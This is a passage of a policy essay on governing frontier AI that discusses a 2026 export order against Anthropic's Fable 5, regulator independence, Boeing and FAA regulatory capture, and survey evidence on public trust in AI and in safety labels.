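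Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in the government's case. The government's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it cut off access for foreign nationals from all countries, whether or not they worked in military intelligence.

The other weakness concerns what counts as an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but people who use Fable 5 get answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights. The department itself explained in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. It might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. That danger is real, but treating every conversation as a transfer of the model would go too far.

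Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he thought the government had at least a plausible legal argument, particularly if the model's answers could help with cyberattacks. But he noted that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House had passed a bill in January to extend them. He called the letter "standardless" and wanted Congress to write a proper framework.

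Critics called the order arbitrary mainly because nobody could say what rule Anthropic had broken. The government published neither its evidence nor a test that the company had failed, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Lutnick gave other developers little guidance when the controls ended, writing that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

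Some also suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The pressure on OpenAI is decent evidence against the simplest version of this theory, because the government was evidently worried about more than one company. But it still treated the two differently, making a request of OpenAI before launch and issuing Anthropic an order after launch.

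According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the order. Outsiders would need CAISI's report to check this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying entirely on "institutional faith" in AI, and the same objection applies to relying entirely on faith in a government's verdict on a model.

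The order also hurt America's allies. Some had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the order, the administration had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to cut off AI that American national security depends on, and foreign governments presumably want the same assurance.

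### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If there was a grudge between the government and Anthropic, it began in February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks or mass surveillance of Americans. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* reports that Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred its AI from Defense Department contracts, and that Anthropic sued.

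The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

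The Pentagon is entitled to buy from someone else if it doesn't like a supplier's terms. Calling the supplier a security risk goes further, because it can drive away other customers. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to any developer that updates a model after selling it, as nearly all do.

This matters for safety regulation because the same administration would run the regulator. A developer that had angered the Pentagon and then failed a safety test might reasonably wonder whether the result was really about safety. It might also hesitate to refuse a dangerous military use.

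### Who can fire the regulator?

One traditional answer is to make the regulator independent of the president. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of those things. *Trump v. Slaughter* is about whether the Constitution lets Congress limit the president's power to fire commissioners in this way. In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep Slaughter out of office while it considered the case, so the statute did not protect her during that time.

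A president who can fire commissioners at will can influence them without firing anyone. Congress could still give an AI commission fixed terms and members from both parties, but the commissioners would know that they might be fired for a decision the president disliked. The Supreme Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI regulator would not have that history.

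The main bills in Congress would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already dismiss, so *Slaughter* changes little for them. It matters more for plans in which a commission supervises an industry body, as the SEC did in the administration's draft. State regulators, such as New York's, are a partial exception because the president cannot fire them.

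CAISI shows how informal this control can be. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The White House may only have wanted better technical advice, but people who test models for danger should probably not take informal instructions from people who have promised not to slow AI down.

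### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Companies can influence a regulator too. Economists call this regulatory capture, and the usual explanation is that a rule may be worth billions to a few companies but only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the companies work much harder to influence it. They may offer officials future jobs or become the only people who understand the subject.

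Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) raises the worry that testing rules favor big companies such as Anthropic, which already pays for extensive tests. That is a fair reason to scrutinize Anthropic's proposals. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models within days of Amodei's June essay on AI policy, so the company had hardly captured the government.

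Aircraft certification is a good test of the worry, especially since Amodei wants AI rules modeled on aviation safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every airplane, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

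The airplane had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without properly explaining the change to the FAA's engineers, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

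A House committee blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Its investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the airplane fly until after the second crash, and grounded it only after most other countries had.

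This was partly capture, but the FAA also lacked staff and information, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate more. Capture and limited capacity reinforce each other, because an agency that can't do its own checks has to rely on the company, which makes the company harder to contradict.

CAISI could easily end up in the same position. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to have staff work beside government evaluators and to provide a "significant compute allocation" for their tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. This help is useful and CAISI should accept it, but CAISI should also be able to run the most important tests without it.

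Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, the FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. The FAA also took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

Even after these changes, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because Boeing had left out four bolts. The FAA then limited Boeing's production, an expensive penalty. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the final airworthiness certificates again. On the whole, the case supports delegation only where a regulator can check the work and is willing to take it back. It is weaker evidence against regulation itself, since flying on American airlines remains extremely safe.

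### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies can also try to influence the lawmakers who set a regulator's powers and budget. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It opposes what it considers excessive state regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state races.

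On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These are early figures, but the industry's opponents of regulation started with much more money.

According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections and the pro-safety ones did well. But industry can still capture an agency quietly in later years, when voters are paying less attention to its rules. A large donation on the pro-safety side also came from a company that the new rules would cover, which is a little uncomfortable.

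### Staff, statutes and judges

Supporters of a government regulator reasonably argue that Congress can address doubts about its competence by hiring better people. Britain's institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher, from Google DeepMind. Paying 100 engineers $500,000 each would cost the United States $50 million a year, about a quarter of what Anthropic plans to spend annually on its evaluation work with Accenture. Congress would have to exempt the engineers from ordinary federal pay rules.

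Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. But the 2027 budget request would cut NIST's biotechnology work by about $20 million, more than CAISI would gain. It seems odd to check whether AI models could help make a pathogen while spending less on biological measurement.

A statute could deal with much of the unfairness. Even on the day it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe ones through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The statute could set a published test for every developer and make an emergency order expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it. Commerce would then have had to defend its evidence against Fable 5 by June 26, and the order might have lapsed if that evidence was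 weak.

Courts help less when there are no deadlines. One company sued over the export order on June 23, but the controls lasted only 18 days, and the dispute over the Pentagon's designation was still going on in November. Judges also tend to trust the executive branch on national security, where they can't easily question secret evidence. A regulator that relied mainly on unclassified tests would be easier to hold to account.

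Private bodies fail too. The credit-rating agencies were private, as were the Boeing employees who felt pressure to approve their employer's work. An industry body would also have had to decide how to respond to Amazon's report in June. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it, and sells AI models of its own, so few members would have more reasons to want a particular answer.

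## Must the industry earn public trust, and how?

Most people can't check for themselves whether a company or an agency has tested an AI model properly, so they have to rely on somebody else. This is why so many proposals for AI safety promise to build public trust. But a company can win trust through good advertising without doing the careful work that makes people safer.

### Trust and trustworthiness

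The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which depends on whether the recipient is honest, competent and reliable. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions of dollars, while some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease. O'Neill therefore doesn't regard more trust as a sensible goal, and in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

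To judge whether a company deserves their trust, people need evidence that an outsider can check. Polls can't provide it, because a company can be popular without being trustworthy. A company's own assurances aren't enough either, because an untrustworthy company has to seem trustworthy to succeed.

It also has to be something that people can use. O'Neill complains that many accountability systems produce documents that only experts can follow, such as the complicated consent forms doctors give patients. A parent may learn almost nothing from a developer's long safety report, even if METR learns a lot from it. The parent would probably do better with a short answer from someone who has seen the records and has nothing to sell, but would then have to trust that person. O'Neill accepts this in a lecture on the University of Cambridge's website, where she says that there is no complete answer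 to the question of who will guard the guardians, and that people need trust precisely because guarantees are incomplete.

People who say that AI companies must earn public trust often run together three claims:

- Companies owe the public evidence that their products and procedures are safe.
- People won't adopt AI unless they trust it.
- Laws make people trust AI.

Sanders (2026) writes in *States are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI* that AI will not succeed commercially without public trust, and that the public won't trust it without assurances of safety and accountability.

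A company that puts other people at risk and controls the evidence about that risk owes them an explanation, even if its customers are happy. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's July test, and OpenAI held most of the records that could explain what happened. If some details would be dangerous to publish, the company can give them to an evaluator in confidence.

Whether people will adopt AI without trusting it, and whether laws make them trust it, are questions of fact.

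### Whom people trust

Several large surveys in 2026 asked Americans about this. In February, the Pew Research Center questioned 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In June, Gallup (2026) asked about confidence in American institutions generally, without mentioning AI. In October, Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked who should regulate AI for *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew returned to the subject in November, as Ludwig (2026) reports in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*.

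| Survey | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% have little or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or none |
| Gallup, June | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in each institution | Higher education 38%, large technology companies 20%, Congress 9% |
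| Navigator Research, October | Pick the three you most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organization 21%, none of those listed 17% |
| Ludwig, November | Confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests | 33% have it, fewer than for any other group in the survey |

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the biggest international study, looks more favorable to the companies. With funding from the accounting firm KPMG, researchers at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how much confidence people had in various institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". In advanced economies, 64% had moderate or high confidence in big technology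 companies, 58% in their government, and at least 78% in universities and in health-care institutions.

Much of the difference from Gallup's results comes from how the pollsters counted middling answers. If Americans who told Gallup they had "some" confidence are included, confidence in large technology companies rises from 20% to 58%, and in higher education from 38% to 75%. The rankings are probably more reliable than the percentages, and universities rank above technology companies in both surveys.

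These surveys don't quite show that people want professors to check AI models. Gillespie and colleagues asked about universities developing and using AI, and Gallup asked about higher education in general. Navigator's "independent experts" option comes closer, but someone who chose it might have had a nonprofit like METR in mind.

Confidence in the government also depends heavily on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government as an AI regulator fell from 70% in 2024, when Biden was president, to 61% in 2026. Among Democrats, it rose from 54% to 74%. A change in the competence of NIST's testers can't explain both shifts, so many people were presumably judging the president. A regulator could therefore lose the trust of many of one party's supporters when the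 presidency changes hands, even if its work stays the same.

Even so, Americans want somebody to regulate AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% would require companies to disclose safety test results, 89% want an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, just after the government had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards.

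People can want the government to have this power and still doubt that it would use it well, just as they can want a fire department and think the local one is badly run. But it is also easy to support "independent safety standards" when pollsters don't mention any drawbacks. Legislators would learn more if pollsters asked how many months people would wait for a better medical chatbot in exchange for an independent review.

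In the 47-country study, 70% said that AI regulation was necessary. Respondents could approve of several kinds of regulator, and most did: 76% expected international laws, 71% wanted industry and government to regulate together, and 69% wanted regulation by their national government. An industry body under public supervision would therefore not clearly go against public opinion, even though few Americans choose AI companies when they have to pick whom they trust most.

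### People use AI they don't trust

Public distrust has not kept AI companies from gaining users in the United States. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in about a year. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

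Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

The same thing happened at work in other countries. In 17 countries that Gillespie's Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI rose from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI at work declined meaningfully in ten of them. The team thinks employees had discovered how often AI makes mistakes, which would make their lower trust better justified.

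Only 27% of employees in the full study never used AI at work. When the researchers asked these people why, 58% said that it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job, and just 12% said that they didn't trust it. So distrust was keeping roughly 3% of all employees away. (The survey was online, which may have left out some of the most reluctant people.)

It seems AI can succeed commercially without public trust. People will use a tool they distrust if it saves them time, particularly when they can check the answer or the stakes are low. Some may also feel they have little choice, since almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

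A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Trust and frequency of use at work had a correlation of 0.46, so differences in trust could account for about a fifth of the differences in use. Part of this correlation probably exists because people who use AI successfully come to trust it. Trust may also matter more when a mistake could be serious. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. They were more open to AI when a human reviewed its work. But discomfort doesn't always stop people from using AI, even for health, since a fifth of American adults had already told Pew in February that they used chatbots for medical advice.

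Distrust may hurt companies more through politics than through sales, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still vote for a candidate who promises to restrict OpenAI. Navigator found that 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation. It also found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

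The market is unlikely to make AI companies trustworthy if customers keep buying from companies they distrust, because a company then loses little by failing to reassure them. Public pressure would have to come instead from voters, courts and business customers, who can demand evidence as a condition of doing business.

### Did rules make railroads and airlines trusted?

Many people who want AI laws appeal to history. In *Congress Must Lead On AI While It Still Can*, an opinion article in The Fulcrum, the lawyer Aya Saed argues that regulation allowed whole industries to grow by giving the public confidence. In her account, railroads flourished because Congress required a uniform track gauge and block signals, which keep trains a safe distance apart. Aviation became central to American power only after Congress created the FAA, and drug companies went global after safety rules reassured patients.

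The dates don't fit this account very well. American railroads had more than 160,000 miles of track by 1890, three years before Congress passed its first major railroad safety law, which required air brakes and automatic couplers. Southern railroads agreed among themselves to adopt a nearly standard gauge in 1886. Congress created the FAA in 1958, when airlines were already carrying tens of millions of passengers a year.

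The Air Commerce Act of 1926, an earlier aviation law, is a better example. Much of the aviation industry wanted the law, under which the federal government began to license pilots and certify aircraft when hardly anyone flew. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and about 173,000 in 1929. It's hard to say how much of the growth came from the law, because Charles Lindbergh also flew across the Atlantic in 1927, airplanes improved, and the government paid airlines to carry mail.

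Food may offer the clearest case of an industry regaining trust. In the early 1880s Germany, France and several other European countries banned American pork, saying that it carried parasites. Congress introduced federal meat inspection in 1890 and 1891, which gave skeptical buyers the kind of evidence they had wanted, and Germany and France lifted their bans in 1891. The example is imperfect because the United States had also threatened tariffs on European goods, and because the buyers who changed their minds were governments rather than shoppers.

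Safety rules can also create trust slowly, by making a product safer. People are relaxed about flying mainly because airliners rarely crash, and few passengers could name the law that requires an airplane's certificate. If AI works the same way, a good law passed in 2027 might not increase trust much until people had seen several years of results. People might briefly feel reassured by a bad law, then lose trust after the first disaster.

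Ron De Jesus makes a similar historical argument about privacy in Bloomberg Law's *We Need to Stop Pretending That AI Regulation Stifles Innovation* (2025). He writes that privacy laws reassured the public and so led more people to adopt wearable health devices and smart home assistants. He gives no figures, and he works for a company that sells privacy software. The devices were also getting cheaper and better, which may have increased adoption too.

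### Does regulation raise trust in AI?

The Melbourne study by Gillespie and colleagues appears at first to support the idea that the industry must earn public trust. In its statistical model of what predicts people's trust in AI, the strongest predictor was an "institutional" factor, with a weight of 0.62. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08.

But the institutional factor combined the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in companies, governments and other bodies to use AI in the public's interest. That confidence is very close to trust in AI, so a strong link between the factor and trust is not surprising. A survey taken at one time also can't show which came first, since people who like AI may assume that current laws make it safe.

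The model also measures what people believe about the law, which can differ a lot from what the law requires. Among people with high incomes, 69% thought existing AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, even though many of these people live under the same laws.

Comparing countries doesn't help the case for regulation much. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Over 90% of people in India, Nigeria and China had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, although China has detailed rules for chatbots and India and Nigeria had no general AI law at the time of the survey. Income, optimism about technology and willingness to criticize powerful institutions in a survey probably explain more of the variation in trust than regulation does.

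The share of Germans who thought AI regulation was adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, even though the EU's AI Act became law between the two surveys, in August 2024. Almost none of the Act's duties had taken effect by the second survey, so this isn't a fair test of it. But the drop does suggest that passing a big law is not enough to reassure people, especially if many of them haven't heard of it.

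O'Neill noticed a similar pattern well before ChatGPT. Over 20 or 30 years, institutions had faced more and more targets, audits and reports, while the public generally reported less trust in them in polls. She was astonished that so few people had investigated why. Scandals could explain both trends, because a scandal makes people suspicious and also leads to new rules. Audits may also uncover misconduct that the public would not otherwise have heard about, in which case the fall in trust is a sign that the audits are working.

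Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than surveys can. In 2023 the psychologist Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues had about 300 people judge AI systems with and without a certification label. The label made people more willing to trust and use the systems, particularly when the stakes were high. But in 2024 Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them.

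If that exception holds more widely, certification would mostly pass on trust that people already have in the certifier. A government seal might then reassure Republicans or Democrats depending on who is president, and a seal from AI companies would reassure few people. But both experiments tested labels rather than laws, and people in an online study have no money or health at stake. The evidence that regulation makes people trust AI is thin, so the case for regulation is stronger if it rests on preventing harm.

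Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of the people they asked said safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The most popular safeguard was the right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86%, and the least popular was assurance by an independent third party, at 74%. This slightly weakens the case for outside audits as a way to earn public trust, though people may just find it easier to picture opting out.

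### Who should act first?

Beier and MacCarthy, who want Congress to license frontier models, write that "only swift legislative action by Congress" can restore trust. MacCarthy had been more cautious a month earlier, when he and Schonander asked whether new laws on catastrophic risk and consumer harm would be enough to reassure Americans and answered, "Probably not." The two articles are compatible if a law is necessary but not sufficient to restore trust. Schonander and MacCarthy's better argument is that a statute is likely to last longer than an executive order, so people have more reason to rely on it.

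Congress could help restore trust even though only 9% of Americans have much confidence in it, because people don't have to admire the legislature to benefit from its laws. Hardly anyone thinks about Congress when taking a prescription drug. Beier and MacCarthy also want Congress to hold export controls on AI to the same standards as the rest of its AI law. Otherwise, they argue, an administration could bypass the new law with another order like the one against Fable 5. This seems right, because people who distrust both companies and the government need protection from both.

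Sanders, who runs the State AI Safety Roundtable, a nonprofit, thinks the states offer the best hope. State inspectors and licensing boards already oversee restaurants, hospitals, nursing homes and child care centers, and people turn to state and local officials first when something goes wrong. Sanders doesn't show that public trust in these officials would extend to AI, and a state that is good at inspecting restaurants may have no expertise in language models.

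His practical argument is stronger. States are large customers, and they also regulate other customers. They administer about a fifth of American health spending through Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and 22 of them are the main regulators of workplace safety. A state could refuse to pay for a diagnostic tool until the seller produced evidence that it worked on patients like those in the program. The state could do this without waiting for Congress, and it is easier to judge whether a tool works for a particular use than whether "AI" is safe.

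O'Neill's work suggests that companies can't leave the job of earning public trust to either kind of legislature. Other people decide whether to trust a company, so the company can only give them good reasons to do so. She says one way to do this is for the company to make itself vulnerable. For example, she trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without asking questions, so it loses money if the socks are bad.

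An AI developer could give evidence that it deserves trust by agreeing to compensate outsiders whom its agents harm, or by letting evaluators publish findings without its approval, as Anthropic has partly done with METR. A promise that the company can quietly rewrite is much weaker evidence, and developers have already weakened some of their safety promises.

The companies are probably best placed to move first because they hold the evidence and could publish more of it now. But a careful company gains little from this if a careless one can publish something that looks equally impressive. A law could require both to report the same things in the same way, and punish false reports, so that outsiders could tell them apart. That would help people judge which companies to trust, even if the average level of trust didn't rise.

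### When a safety label wins too much trust

O'Neill says that forms of audit that "encourage trust in the untrustworthy" are not worth having. One early internet privacy seal did encourage such trust. Websites paid the company TRUSTe to certify their privacy practices and displayed its seal. In the 2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were low enough to let them in. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did not have this problem. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

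Even an honest and fairly accurate label can expose more people to danger. In an invented example, 100 AI products each have 1,000 potential users, and 20 of the products are unsafe. Without labels, 40% of potential users try each product. An auditor then labels all 80 safe products but also, by mistake, 10 of the unsafe ones. Now 80% of potential users try each labeled product and 20% try each unlabeled one, so the number of people who try an unsafe product rises from 8,000 to 10,000.

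| Invented figures | Users of safe products | Users of unsafe products | Share of users with an unsafe product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 32,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Labels | 64,000 | 10,000 | 13.5% |

The average user is safer, and twice as many people benefit from safe products, but 2,000 more people use unsafe ones. That could be a good trade-off for homework helpers and a terrible one for products that can kill. The label would reduce the number of people at risk if the auditor caught more unsafe products, or if users stayed a little suspicious of products that had passed.

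A label can also mislead people about what the auditor tested. If a chatbot passed CAISI's tests for hacking and weapons and its maker advertised it as "government tested", a parent might reasonably assume that someone had checked that it was safe for a lonely 14-year-old. A label that listed the version, the test date and the dangers tested would probably win less trust, but more of that trust would be justified.
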